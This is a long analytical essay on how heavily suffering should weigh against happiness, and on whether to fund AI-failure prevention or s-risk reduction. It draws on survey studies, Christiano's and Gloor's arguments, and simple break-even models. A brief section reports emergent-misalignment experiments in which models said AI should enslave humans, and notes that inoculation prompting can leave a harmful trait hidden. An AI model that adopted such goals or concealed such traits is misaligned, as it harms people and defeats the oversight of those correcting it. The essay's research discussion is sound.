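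Evolution may also have biased people in favour of happiness. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger describes an "existence bias", a drive to prolong one's own existence almost no matter what. The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that this makes people too ready to believe that happiness can outweigh suffering, because that belief makes existence look worthwhile. This argument has some force. Animals would want to go on living whatever the balance of pleasure and pain in their lives, so the will to live is poor evidence that the balance is good. But natural selection would also have given them a horror of intense pain, whatever its moral importance, so anyone who discounts the will to live for this reason should discount the horror too. Discounting both still leaves the value of k open, because the idea that happiness and suffering are mirror images is also just an intuition.

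### What people answer in surveys

The fullest evidence on ordinary opinion comes from *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), which reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. In the three that bear most directly on k, the participants were Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and paid 35 cents each.

In Study 1a, participants imagined a world of 1,000 people. Some consistently had extremely positive experiences, similar to falling in love, and the rest had extremely negative ones, similar to being tortured. Participants estimated what percentage of people would have to be happy for it to be better that this world existed than that it didn't. Other participants answered the same question about the percentage of time that each person spent happy.

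Study 1b added a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the best bliss imaginable) and varied whether the feelings were extreme or very mild. Study 1c used only mild feelings. The researchers told participants that the good and bad experiences were exactly equally intense, and that a typical person would consider an hour of each, taken together, neutral.

The last column below converts the average percentage into happy people (or hours) per unhappy one.

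| Comparison | Participants | Average share that must be happy | Happy per unhappy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: extreme feelings, different people | 474 across 1a | 75.6% | 3.1 |
| 1a: extreme feelings, within each life | | 75.0% | 3.0 |
| 1b: extreme happiness, extreme suffering | 356 across 1b | 72.0% | 2.6 |
| 1b: mild happiness, extreme suffering | | 82.0% | 4.5 |
| 1b: extreme happiness, mild suffering | | 61.9% | 1.6 |
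| 1b: mild happiness, mild suffering | | 64.6% | 1.8 |
| 1c: equally intense mild feelings, different people | 278 across 1c | 61.8% | 1.6 |
| 1c: equally intense mild feelings, within each life | | 60.4% | 1.5 |

Study 1c is the most informative about k because it holds intensity equal. Its average answers imply a k of about 1.5, but the most common answer was 51%, the answer a classical utilitarian would give, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%. Only 19.6% gave one of those answers in Study 1b, which compared mild feelings with less emphasis on their being equally intense. Unequal intensity therefore probably accounts for part of the asymmetry, as the evolutionary explanation predicts, but some asymmetry remains when intensity is held equal.

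The remaining part is what Ord finds absurd. Under the terms of Study 1c, a person who was happy 55% of the time would consider her life good on balance, yet the average answer implies that it is no better than nothing. Caviola and colleagues note that these two judgments don't contradict each other. But defenders of a k of 1.5 can't appeal here to the person's own exchange rate, because the researchers set it at 1.

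Averaging percentages also hides high ratios. If one participant answers 50% and another 99%, the average is 74.5%, or about three to one, although the second wants 99 happy people for each unhappy one.

Study 1b gives stranger results if one reads its scale literally. A person at −100 suffers a hundred times as much as a person at −1, so a classical utilitarian would want more than 100 people at +1 for each person at −100. Participants wanted about 4.5, which makes k roughly 0.05. They wanted 1.6 people at +100 for each person at −1, which makes k about 160. No sensible view includes both values. Participants seem to have compared the numbers of people and then adjusted a little for intensity.

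People's answers are often insensitive to magnitude. Caviola and colleagues cite a finding that people will pay about the same to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. In *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, Althaus grants that many respondents may make up their numbers, but he thinks using such numbers is often better than making the whole decision arbitrarily.

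### Buttons, new people and very large numbers

Much higher ratios appear when people have to cause the suffering themselves. In a pilot study by Rozin and Royzman, 14 participants imagined a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. Nobody would press it. Asked how many minutes of pleasure would change their minds, they gave 800 as the lowest answer. In another version, the pleasure went to several people for a minute each, and all but one participant thought no number of people would be large enough. Caviola's group ran a pilot with 172 people, who could push a button to create a new world. Participants typically required roughly 100 happy people for each unhappy one, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering.

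Many people think it wrong to hurt one person for another's benefit even when the result is better overall. The refusals behind these answers may express that rule, so the answers shouldn't be read simply as a k of 100 or 800. Ord similarly argues that a utopia founded on the forced suffering of innocent people repels us partly because the suffering and the joy are so closely connected. A funder choosing between prevention and softening isn't torturing anybody, so a ratio that includes this reluctance would be too high for that choice.

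Althaus expected in 2018 that people would answer differently if asked about creating people rather than preserving them. The later experiments suggest that creation alone doesn't make people more averse to suffering. In Study 2a, 157 participants imagined adding one person to a world of a million people in a neutral state, and rated the result from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good. Adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 on average, and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 3.08. These averages are almost equally far from 4, although the researchers had predicted that the unhappy person would shift the rating more.

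Participants can't express a ratio of 100 on a seven-point scale, however, and Study 2a had no question about preserving anybody, so the comparison is loose. The economist Dean Spears asked a related question in 2019 about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% of participants thought two possibilities were relevant: that the child's life might be full of happiness and that it might be full of suffering. Only 15% thought the possible suffering alone was relevant.

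Population size has a large effect. In another experiment by Caviola and colleagues, Americans compared civilisations of 1,000 and 10,000 people, then of 1 million and 10 million, then of 1 billion and 10 billion. Each had several Earth-like planets and enough resources. When everyone was happy, participants preferred 10,000 people to 1,000 but preferred 1 billion to 10 billion. Their median ideal size for a happy civilisation was 1.5 million. When everyone was miserable, they preferred the smaller civilisation, and more strongly as the numbers grew.

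The Center for Reducing Suffering infers that most people would rather prevent a vast miserable population than create a vast happy one, and that this gap would probably persist or widen at astronomical sizes. The first inference fairly describes average opinion. The second extends the pattern far beyond 10 billion people, and some participants may have worried about overpopulation despite the instructions. Ord distrusts all such intuitions because the suffering of a million people and of a billion people feel much the same when imagined. The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that the idea of adding up many small goods until they outweigh something terrible also relies on an intuition, and that Ord has given no reason to trust that intuition more.

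Some of the answers fit no exchange rate. Participants thought that adding suffering people to a miserable world improved it if the newcomers suffered less than the rest and so raised the average. Adding them increases suffering and adds no happiness, so it lowers H − kS at every positive k. Participants gave more weight to the total when the researchers prompted them to reflect.

The largest poll is the least useful for estimating k. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked 14,866 people what a future civilisation should strive for, and about a third ranked minimising suffering first. Someone with any k, including 1, could have given that answer.

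### The finite ratios on offer

Ord argues for a k of 1, on a scale set by each person's own wellbeing. Popper's appeal for help, Rachels's comparison of suffering with ecstasy, and the work of Mayerfeld and of Arrhenius and Bykvist all support giving suffering more weight, but they don't specify how much more. Hurka's diminishing value could justify a very high k in a very large future, but how high depends entirely on how fast the value diminishes.

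The figures come from reported intuitions. They are about 1.5 for equally intense mild feelings, about 3 for torture against falling in love, roughly 100 for creating a new world, and 800 or more for pressing Rozin and Royzman's button. Tomasik's k of more than 2 for torture also rests on intuition. A funder can find somebody's intuition to support almost any k from 1 to several hundred, but the arguments for a k above 1 don't determine how far above 1 it should be.

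## The ratio at which softening overtakes prevention

Whether a k of 100, say, is high enough to send money to softening depends on what the money would achieve in each place, and working that out takes a model. The one below is this reference's own illustration, built from quantities that writers on the subject already use. It has these inputs:

- Pf is the probability of AI failure, which loses a future containing G units of happiness.
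- Ps is the probability of severe failure, which creates S units of suffering.
- a is the fraction by which one more unit of effort on prevention cuts Pf.
- b is the fraction by which one more unit of effort on softening cuts Ps.
- c is the cross-effect of prevention on suffering: the same unit of prevention cuts expected severe suffering by the fraction c·a.
- k is the exchange rate, in the same units as G and S.

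A unit of effort might be a million dollars or ten researchers for a year, as long as it is the same for prevention and softening.

One unit of prevention secures a·Pf·G units of happiness in expectation. It also averts c·a·Ps·S units of suffering, each of which counts k times. One unit of softening secures no happiness and averts b·Ps·S units of suffering. The two gains are therefore:

prevention: a(Pf·G + c·k·Ps·S)

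softening: b·k·Ps·S

Setting them equal and solving for k gives the break-even ratio:

k* = a·Pf·G / ((b − c·a)·Ps·S)

The numerator is the happiness that prevention secures, and the denominator is the suffering that softening averts beyond what prevention averts. For someone whose k is higher than k*, the next unit of effort does more good in softening than in prevention, and the reverse holds if their k is lower. If b is no larger than c·a, prevention does more good at every finite ratio, because it averts at least as much suffering and also secures the happiness.

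The formula treats softening as making severe failure less likely. A measure that made severe failure 1% less bad instead of 1% less likely would have the same value, because only the product Ps·S matters. The formula also applies only to the next unit of effort, and a and b will shrink as spending increases.

### Christiano's guesses

In 2017 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied online to someone who thought that outcomes with astronomical suffering were about a million times worse than extinction. Christiano didn't accept that figure, but he agreed that anyone who did should worry mainly about suffering. He guessed that such outcomes were about 100 times less likely than the more familiar existential risks, and that the available measures against them were perhaps 10 times less effective. He thought these differences were too small to offset a factor of a million.

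With placeholder values of 10% for Pf and 1% for a, those guesses make Ps and b both 0.1%. Let G and S both be a billion units, and let c be 0, so prevention has no effect on severe suffering. One unit of prevention lowers the chance of failure from 10% to 9.9%, which is worth a million units of happiness. One unit of softening lowers the chance of severe failure from 0.1% to 0.0999%, which averts a thousand units of suffering. The break-even ratio is a million divided by a thousand, or 1,000.

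The threshold of 1,000 doesn't depend on the placeholder values of Pf and a, as long as severe failure is 100 times less likely and softening is 10 times less effective. If k is a million, a unit of softening does 1,000 times as much good as a unit of prevention, so Christiano was right about what his correspondent's view implied. If k is 100, a unit of softening does a tenth as much good as a unit of prevention.

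The value of k* depends heavily on the assumption that G equals S. "A million times worse" compares whole outcomes, so it already combines the exchange rate with the sizes of the two futures. In the model's terms it is k·S/G, which equals k only when G equals S. If a good future turned all its resources into happiness, while a failed AI spent 0.1% of the same resources on programs that suffer, with equal yields per joule, S would be a thousandth of G. k* would then rise from 1,000 to a million.

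Christiano seems to have meant the larger kind of suffering. He thought that even a negative utilitarian should care only about optimised suffering, which an agent produces on purpose and as efficiently as it can. He also thought that, apart from conflict, few of the scenarios under discussion were likely to lead to it. Setting S equal to G is reasonable for optimised suffering, but it greatly overstates the value of softening if the suffering is a by-product of an AI's planning.

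His factor of 10 also applied only to direct measures, such as making civilisation less vulnerable to extortion. He thought studying suffering risks and looking for better measures was much more attractive, and worth some resources even for people with an ordinary exchange rate. If such research were as effective per unit as prevention, b would equal a and k* would fall to 100.

Christiano rejected the figure of a million partly for an arithmetical reason. Suppose a severe failure contains a million units of suffering, but it is uncertain how much happiness a good future could contain. There is a 75% chance that happiness is weak and the good future contains 1 unit. There is a 25% chance that future minds can produce happiness as efficiently as suffering, as Shulman expects by default, and the good future contains a million units. The ratio of suffering to happiness is a million in the first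 case and 1 in the second, so the average ratio is about 750,000. However, the good future's expected happiness is about 250,000 units, so the suffering in a severe failure is only about 4 times as large.

The model should use the smaller figure, because k* depends on the expected size of each outcome. Christiano thought there was a good chance, perhaps more than 25%, that good experiences could be produced as efficiently as bad ones. On these invented numbers, that chance alone would move someone from strongly favouring softening to favouring prevention.

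This argument works when the uncertainty is about a quantity, such as how much happiness a joule can yield, but less well when it is about k itself. Someone unsure whether k is 1 or a million could fix the value of suffering and let the value of happiness vary, or do the reverse. The two calculations give very different averages, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either.

### Separate and nested risks

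So far c has been 0, as if prevention and softening dealt with separate dangers. Setting c to 1 reverses the conclusion completely.

Imagine 100,000 equally likely futures. AI fails in 10,000 of them, and 100 of those failures are severe. One unit of prevention turns 100 of the failures into successes. If c is 1, prevention reduces severe failures by the same fraction as failures in general, which here is 1%, so one of the 100 failures it prevents would have been severe. One unit of softening cuts severe failures by 0.1%, or a tenth of one future. Prevention therefore averts ten times as much suffering as softening and also adds about 100 good futures, so even someone who gave happiness no weight would choose it.

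If instead all 100 prevented failures were harmless, the number of severe failures would stay at 100 and c would be 0. So c depends on which failures prevention removes, and knowing that every severe failure is also an AI failure isn't enough to determine it.

Some astronomical suffering could have causes other than AI failure. A dictator might inflict it through an AI that does exactly what he wants. DiGiovanni also counts "natural" s-risks, in which animals suffer on other planets with nobody intervening. He concludes that alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks from AI. If it isn't sufficient, even complete success at prevention would leave some of the suffering, so c is below 1.

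Suppose a modeller counts suffering from every source in Ps·S, and half of it comes from AI failures. If prevention removes those failures evenly and doesn't affect the other sources, c is 0.5. The table shows how k* changes with c and with the effectiveness of softening relative to prevention (b/a), when severe outcomes are 100 times less likely than failure and G equals S.

| Effectiveness of softening (b/a) | c = 0 | c = 0.05 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
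|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | none | none |
| 1 | 100 | 105 | 200 | none |
| 10 | 10 | 10.05 | 10.5 | 11.1 |

With Christiano's guess of 0.1, an overlap (c) of 0.05 doubles the break-even ratio, and an overlap of 0.1 leaves no break-even ratio at all. Nobody can estimate c to within 0.1, so on his guesses the choice between "separate" and "nested" almost determines the answer before any ethical question is considered. If softening is instead ten times as effective as prevention, c hardly matters and a k of about 11 is always enough.

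Christiano thought work on extortion was less urgent than alignment because a civilisation that gets alignment right can deal with extortion later, while one that fails may be stuck with an AI that reasons badly about threats. If he is right, some of the suffering from extortion would happen only after an alignment failure, so preventing the failure would also prevent that suffering.

DiGiovanni gives a reason to doubt the 0.1. Like Gloor, he thinks that avoiding the worst outcomes may be easier than fully succeeding at alignment, because it may only require solving certain parts of the problem. He adds that those parts must be hard or obscure enough that other people wouldn't solve them anyway. Backup goals and surrogate goals might meet this condition, but their effectiveness is unknown, so his argument supports a wider range for b/a rather than a particular higher number.

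Prevention could also cause some of the suffering that softening is meant to avert, for instance by turning a harmless failure into a near miss. In that case c is negative. If c is −1 and Christiano's other guesses are unchanged, k* falls from 1,000 to about 91.

### A model with no suffering in it

The exchange rate between suffering and happiness doesn't matter if AI failure is never worse than nothing. Softening failure is still useful in a 2025 model that makes this assumption.

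The model rests on the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis, according to which little value would be lost if humanity never spread into space. Alien civilisations would claim most of the resources that humanity left behind and would use them about as well. The model's supporting estimates are that aliens would recover 84% of those resources and create 90% as much value from each unit, which together preserve about 75% of the value. (Both figures are speculative, as the model's presentation makes plain.)

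There are three possible outcomes. Humanity founds a spacefaring civilisation whose values are aligned, which is worth 1. Humanity founds one whose values are misaligned, which is worth 0. Or humanity founds none, and aliens take the resources. Let p be the probability that humanity founds a civilisation, q the probability that it is aligned if so, and C the value that aliens create otherwise. Expected value is then

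p·q + (1 − p)·C

where C is q multiplied by the share of value that aliens preserve.

The model compares four idealised interventions. Work on nuclear and biological risks raises p. "Plan B" AI safety makes a misaligned AI less likely to spread into space. "Updated" AI safety raises q. "Initial" AI safety, which represents the field's current aims, divides its effort equally between raising p and raising q. The chance of alignment is 50% in the optimistic scenario and 1% in the pessimistic one. In both, a misaligned AI has a 50% chance of founding a civilisation. Each column is marked with the share of the value that aliens are assumed to preserve, either 0% or 75%.

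| Value of a little more effort | Optimistic, 0% | Optimistic, 75% | Pessimistic, 0% | Pessimistic, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and biological risk | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Plan B AI safety | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| Updated AI safety | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Initial AI safety | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.012 | 0.010 |

These figures are based on the assumption that a given effort shifts the log-odds of an event by a fixed amount, so it changes a probability of 50% much more than one of 1%. Multiplying each raw gain by x(1 − x), where x is the event's probability, accounts for this. In the optimistic scenario, q is two thirds, so the updated score for AI safety is 2/3 × 1/3, or 0.22.

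Plan B is a form of softening, since it is meant to improve what happens if alignment fails. All of its value comes from leaving resources for aliens who might use them well. With no aliens it is worthless, because a misaligned civilisation and an empty universe are both worth 0. If aliens would preserve 75% of the value, Plan B is worth more than half as much as the best intervention in the optimistic scenario and about a fifth as much in the pessimistic one.

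The numbers in the table are the same whether k is 1 or a million, because the exchange rate multiplies suffering and no outcome in the model has a negative value. S is therefore 0, so softening gains nothing by averting suffering, and the formula for k* divides by zero. Someone with a very high k should reject the model's inputs as well as its conclusions, because they would give a negative value to a misaligned civilisation with even a few suffering programs in it.

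To extend the model, suppose that a misaligned civilisation is x times as bad as an aligned one is good, and that the value of the aliens stays at 0.5, as in the optimistic scenario. Plan B then gains 0.25(0.5 + x), and updated AI safety gains 0.22(1 + x). Plan B overtakes updated AI safety when x passes 3.5. If a misaligned civilisation contained a tenth as much suffering as an aligned one contains happiness, this threshold would correspond to a k of 35.

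But the aliens may fail at alignment too. If their misaligned civilisations are as bad as ours, leaving them the resources does less good as x rises, and Plan B never catches up in this scenario. An assumption about aliens can therefore matter as much as the exchange rate. Most funders will reasonably give the 35 very little weight, but the extension shows that k matters once failure can be worse than nothing.

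### Probabilities for failure

Researchers have published many estimates of something close to Pf. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. In the best-known question, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which used an adapted version of the question, reports a 2023 median of 5% and mean of 16.2% among 1,321 researchers.

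AI Impacts published the latest round in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. The Hungarian financial news site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the median had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled the answers to three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

Only about one in ten invited researchers replied, and Portfolio notes that people at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts sampled from. The answers also varied with the wording of the question, and in the 2023 round Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

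IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* mentions a lower estimate from an earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament, which put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a higher median estimate, in the 40–60% range, from people asked before a Harvard event on AI risk, but they had chosen to attend.

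In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Christiano has also become more worried. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports 241 language models' answers to the AI Impacts question. The models were trained on overlapping collections of human writing, so their agreement with the researchers is weak evidence that the researchers are right.

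None of these figures is quite Pf. A human group might use AI to disempower everyone else, which would count as a "yes" to AI Impacts but not as an AI failure in the sense used here. An AI might also take control and create a good future, which would disempower humanity without losing G. For the model, 10% is a reasonable round number for Pf, with a wide range of 3% to 50%.

How much the choice matters depends again on whether the risks are nested. The table still uses Christiano's factor of 10 for effectiveness, with G equal to S and c at 0. In the middle column, Ps is a separate risk fixed at 0.1%. In the last column, 1% of failures are always severe.

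| Pf | k* if Ps is fixed at 0.1% | k* if 1% of failures are severe |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 300 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 18.3% | 1,830 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 1,000 |

If severe failure is a fixed share of all failures, a funder who becomes more pessimistic about AI has no reason to change k*, the ratio at which softening overtakes prevention, because both risks have grown in proportion. The survey's rise from 5% to 10% doubles k* only for a funder who thinks the risk of severe suffering has stayed the same.

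### Probabilities for severe failure

Published figures for Ps are much harder to find. AI Impacts' extinction question doesn't distinguish a failure that leaves the universe empty from one that fills it with suffering. DiGiovanni discusses how likely s-risks are but doesn't give a number. He points out that there is no direct evidence that such outcomes occur, and that most intelligent agents would have goals other than increasing suffering. But he also argues that technology may let powerful agents settle space and cause far more suffering than before, if doing so serves their goals. These reasons support his view that the worst s-risks are much less likely than extinction, but they don't show whether the difference is a factor of 10 or 10,000.

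Estimates of probability and S also depend on how s-risk is defined. An s-risk is presumably much less likely under DiGiovanni's strict definition than under Sotala and Gloor's loose one, but each case involves more suffering. Combining a high probability from the loose definition with a huge S from the strict one would greatly overstate expected suffering.

The relative effectiveness of softening is at least as uncertain, since nobody can observe an AI failure that didn't happen. Christiano's factor of 10 is a guess. If the Existence Neutrality model's assumption about log-odds were applied to both kinds of work, they would be about equally effective, and k* would fall from 1,000 to about 90 with Pf at 10% and Ps at 0.1%.

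A funder without a good estimate of Ps can instead use the formula to find how likely severe failure must be for softening to do better than prevention. The table shows this threshold for four exchange rates given by survey respondents, assuming Pf = 10%, G = S and c = 0.

| Exchange rate (k) | Ps needed if softening is a tenth as effective | Ps needed if it is equally effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 6.7% |
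| 3 | 33% | 3.3% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 800 | 0.125% | 0.0125% |

The first two figures in the middle column are impossible if every severe failure is an AI failure, since AI fails only 10% of the time. The figure of 6.7% is possible, but two-thirds of failures would then be severe, and prevention would almost certainly avert some of them, raising the requirement further. So with an exchange rate as low as 1.5 or 3, softening has to be considerably more effective per unit than prevention, or S has to be much larger than G.

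At a k of 100, whether softening overtakes prevention depends on whether the probability of severe failure is closer to 1% or 0.1%, and on whether softening is as effective as prevention or only a tenth as effective. On Christiano's guesses for both, a funder with that exchange rate would still choose prevention, which would be ten times as valuable as softening.

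## When prevention itself changes the amount of suffering

On Christiano's guesses, a funder with an exchange rate of 100 should put the next unit of effort into prevention. That advice assumes prevention leaves the amount of severe suffering unchanged (c = 0), which is unlikely. Alignment research probably averts some suffering that a failed AI would have caused. It may also add some, by turning harmless failures into near misses or bringing about a flourishing future in which some minds still suffer.

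Take again the 100,000 equally likely futures in which AI fails 10,000 times and 100 of those failures are severe. One unit of prevention turns 100 failures into successes. With these numbers, c is simply how many severe failures' worth of suffering the unit of prevention averts on balance:

c = r − n − 100s

- r is the number of severe failures among the 100 that prevention removes.
- n is the number of severe failures that the same research adds, by turning some of the remaining 9,900 failures into near misses.
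- s is the suffering in an average successful future, as a fraction of the suffering in a severe failure. It counts 100 times because there are 100 new successes.

If prevention removes failures evenly, r is 1. A single new near miss would then bring c back to 0, and so would successes that each contain a hundredth as much suffering as a severe failure.

The table keeps the rest of Christiano's guesses, with G equal to S. When c is negative, prevention does more harm than good above a second threshold.

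| Cross-effect (c) | Softening overtakes prevention at k* | Prevention does harm above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or more | no finite ratio | never |
| 0.05 | 2,000 | never |
| 0 | 1,000 | never |
| −0.05 | 667 | 2,000 |
| −0.5 | 167 | 200 |
| −1 | 91 | 100 |

Suppose that successes contain no suffering and r is 1. If prevention adds 0.9 near misses on average, c is 0.1, and prevention is the better choice at every finite exchange rate. If it adds 1.5, c is −0.5, and anyone with a k above 200 should think prevention is worse than doing nothing. The two cases differ by 0.6 failures in 9,900, or about six in 100,000, and no forecast of advanced AI is anywhere near that precise.

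### By-products and near misses

Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, concludes that alignment research is probably good, but with high variance, from the perspective of people whose values lead them to work mainly on making bad outcomes less likely.

An AI indifferent to suffering would create suffering minds for the slightest benefit to its goals, whereas one that cared about suffering would give up some benefit to avoid it. It might run fewer or coarser simulations of evolution and use slightly less efficient robots that were happy most of the time. Gloor thinks this could prevent most of the suffering in a future that AI controls. The argument is persuasive because even a modest aversion to suffering is enough when suffering is only a by-product, provided that the AI has an alternative that sacrifices little.

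However, alignment research also changes how AI fails. As researchers get better at giving an AI human goals, more of the failures will involve goals that are close to human ones. In Gloor's example, an AI tries to make humanlike beings comfortable but makes them miserable. Human values also expose an AI to extortion, because rival AIs can threaten to do what humans hate. They would have no reason to make such threats against a paperclip maximiser.

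Gloor also includes cases in which the AI does exactly what its makers wanted. The makers may settle too early on a definition of suffering that leaves out insect-like digital minds. An AI with a random goal would ignore those minds too, but it would have less reason to create them. Humans value sentient life, so an aligned AI might run nature simulations for their beauty, or games whose characters can suffer. Since such an AI hasn't failed, the suffering it causes belongs in s, not n.

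One online commenter pictured the possible AIs as a landscape, mostly a flat plain of AIs that simply kill everyone. A tall, thin peak represents success, and an astronomically deep pit surrounds it. Prevention moves AIs off the plain, so its value depends on how many land in the pit for each one that reaches the peak. If the pit is as deep as the peak is high, and k is 100, one AI in the pit cancels the gain from 100 on the peak. Gloor is less alarmed because he expects the vast majority of flawed attempts to contain no more suffering than a typical unaligned AI. Most of the ground around the peak would then be level with the plain, with a few very deep holes.

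The amount of suffering in each near miss matters as much as the number of near misses. A near miss with ten times the suffering of an ordinary severe failure counts as ten in n. If a unit of prevention removed one ordinary severe failure and added one such near miss, c would be −9 and k* about 11. The multiple could be far higher. Suppose an ordinary severe failure contains only by-product suffering, a thousandth as much as a good future contains happiness. A near miss that filled the universe with misery could then contain as much suffering as 1,000 ordinary severe failures, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of creating it would cancel the reduction in suffering from removing one of those failures.

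Some alignment projects carry much less of this risk than others. Gloor favours corrigible systems, which let people correct them, because they leave more time to notice a flaw. He also suggests first building an AI that has little impact beyond making the world more stable, and he agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that early designs shouldn't attempt a full specification of human values. An AI that was never given a full specification can't end up pursuing a slightly inverted version of it. Gloor expects alignment research to be roughly neutral or slightly positive for downside-focused values if researchers pay little attention to the worst outcomes, and strongly positive if they pay a lot. So funders partly control c, and it makes little sense to estimate one value for the whole field.

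Gloor has since pointed out that AI companies would try to align their systems even if every altruistically motivated researcher stopped. Many near misses may therefore be possible whatever a donor does, and an extra researcher who worries about them could lower n. He also expects ordinary alignment work to affect s-risks less than the most targeted measures would, whether it raises or lowers them, because its influence is indirect and its direction uncertain. In the model, this means c·a is smaller in magnitude than b. The break-even ratio then can't fall below half its value at c = 0, which here is 500, so a funder with k at 100 would still choose prevention. But if softening is as weak as Christiano guessed, Gloor's claim requires c to lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that.

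### What trained models show

The closest thing to direct evidence is the experiments on emergent misalignment, in which models produced answers saying that AI should enslave humans. An AI with a random goal would have no reason to favor that. The models still represented what people care about, but their answers opposed it, as an AI's goals would in the worst near misses.

This makes near misses more plausible, but it is very weak evidence about c. The researchers trained the models on bad examples, so the result doesn't show what happens when an honest attempt at alignment falls slightly short. The models also didn't create any minds that could suffer. Most importantly, c depends on a comparison between more alignment research and less, and the result shows only that a cruel failure is possible.

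Inoculation prompting is a slightly closer example, because it is meant as a remedy. A treated model may look corrected while something harmful remains, since prompts like those used in training can bring the unwanted trait back. But nobody knows whether a treated model's failure would cause more suffering than an untreated one's.

A more relevant experiment would take models with different amounts of alignment training, make them all fail in the same way, and count how often each one deliberately harms people instead of ignoring them. At the rates in the example above, distinguishing 0.9 near misses from 1.5 would take hundreds of thousands of trials. The researchers would then have to assume that superintelligent systems fail in the same proportions as today's models.

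### Misery inside a successful future

Alignment could succeed and still leave a great deal of suffering. Gloor describes a future with an astronomically large population in which 99% of individuals are very well off and 1% suffer greatly. He counts this as an s-risk, although people who care most about creating happiness may think such a future is well worth bringing about.

If the misery is exactly as intense as the happiness, each 100 lives are worth 99 − k. That comes to 98 for a classical utilitarian and 89 at an exchange rate of 10. The value reaches zero at 99, and at 1,000 it is −901. (Lexical views reject this future whatever the numbers, if the misery is of the kind they refuse to trade.)

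In the formula for k*, the happiness of the 99 belongs in G and the misery of the one belongs in c. Subtracting the misery from G as well would count it twice. In the running example, a good future with a billion units of happiness would contain about 10.1 million units of suffering, or 1.01% of a severe failure. The 100 new successes would together contain as much suffering as 1.01 severe failures, so c would be −1.01 if prevention had no other effect on suffering. Softening would overtake prevention at a k of about 90. Prevention would do more harm than good above a k of 99, the same point at which the good future stops being worth having.

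Althaus's rule in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* compares the exchange rate with the expected ratio. It gives the same threshold here, because this future has 99 happy lives for every miserable one, an expected ratio of 99. The rule works when the alternative is an empty universe. A failed AI may not leave the universe empty, so we have to subtract the suffering in a failure from the suffering in a success. The next table makes this subtraction for the same future, assuming that failures contain no happiness.

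| Miserable lives in the average failure, using the same resources | Success is better than failure up to |
|---|---|
| 0 | k = 99 |
| 0.5 | k = 198 |
| 0.9 | k = 990 |
| 1 or more | any finite k |

In the running example, one failure in 100 is severe and contains as much suffering as a good future contains happiness. For every 100 lives in the successful future, the average failure therefore contains 0.99 miserable lives, and success is better than the average failure if k is below 9,900. Someone with a k of 1,000 would value those 100 lives at −901 and the average failure at −990, so they could welcome alignment research even if they think success is much worse than no lives at all.

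Gloor makes a similar distinction between AI and other extinction risks. A pandemic or nuclear war that killed everyone would greatly reduce the chance that anyone settles space, whereas a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would probably settle space itself. (He guesses that 80–93% of large biological or nuclear catastrophes would only delay settlement while the survivors rebuilt.) Someone can therefore consistently be lukewarm about preventing pandemics for the sake of the far future and enthusiastic about preventing AI failure. Althaus's rule can explain the lukewarm attitude to pandemics but not the enthusiasm about AI.

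The expected ratio also depends on what one counts as good and bad. Althaus imagines a classical utilitarian and an AI that wants many paperclips and few spam emails. Both can expect the same future, with 1,000 times as much pleasure as suffering and ten times as many spam emails as paperclips. The utilitarian's expected ratio is 1,000 and the AI's is 0.1. Human disagreements are milder, but someone who values friendship and knowledge as well as pleasure will also report a different ratio from a hedonist with the same forecast.

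Funders could also pay directly for work that makes successful futures less flawed. Gloor argues that people with virtually any value system would want to remove the misery of the 1% if this didn't reduce anyone else's happiness. Such work would lower s and so raise c, making alignment research a better use of money for people who care most about suffering.

### How good a surviving future would be

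Gloor guesses that a utopia with near-maximal happiness and only some suffering is about 40 times less likely than the vast range of futures in which humanity or its successors settle space and achieve much less. His own estimate was nearer 100 times before he adjusted it for other people's optimism. He thinks there are many more ways to miss utopia than to reach it, and that competition usually hinders sensible collective choices. He might raise the chance of utopia, given space settlement, to as much as 10% if many countries banned factory farming or if a breakthrough in alignment made the field's pessimists more hopeful.

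His 40 compares how likely different kinds of future are, not how much suffering and happiness they contain. Suppose there are 41 equally likely futures, one of them ideal with 100 units of happiness. If each of the other 40 contains one unit of happiness and one of suffering, the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is 140 to 40, or 3.5. If each contains ten units of happiness and a tenth of a unit of suffering, the ratio is 500 to 4, or 125. Gloor's guess is compatible with both. He thinks that futures with almost nothing but misery are also very rare, and that most futures with a lot of suffering contain some happiness, or even a lot of it.

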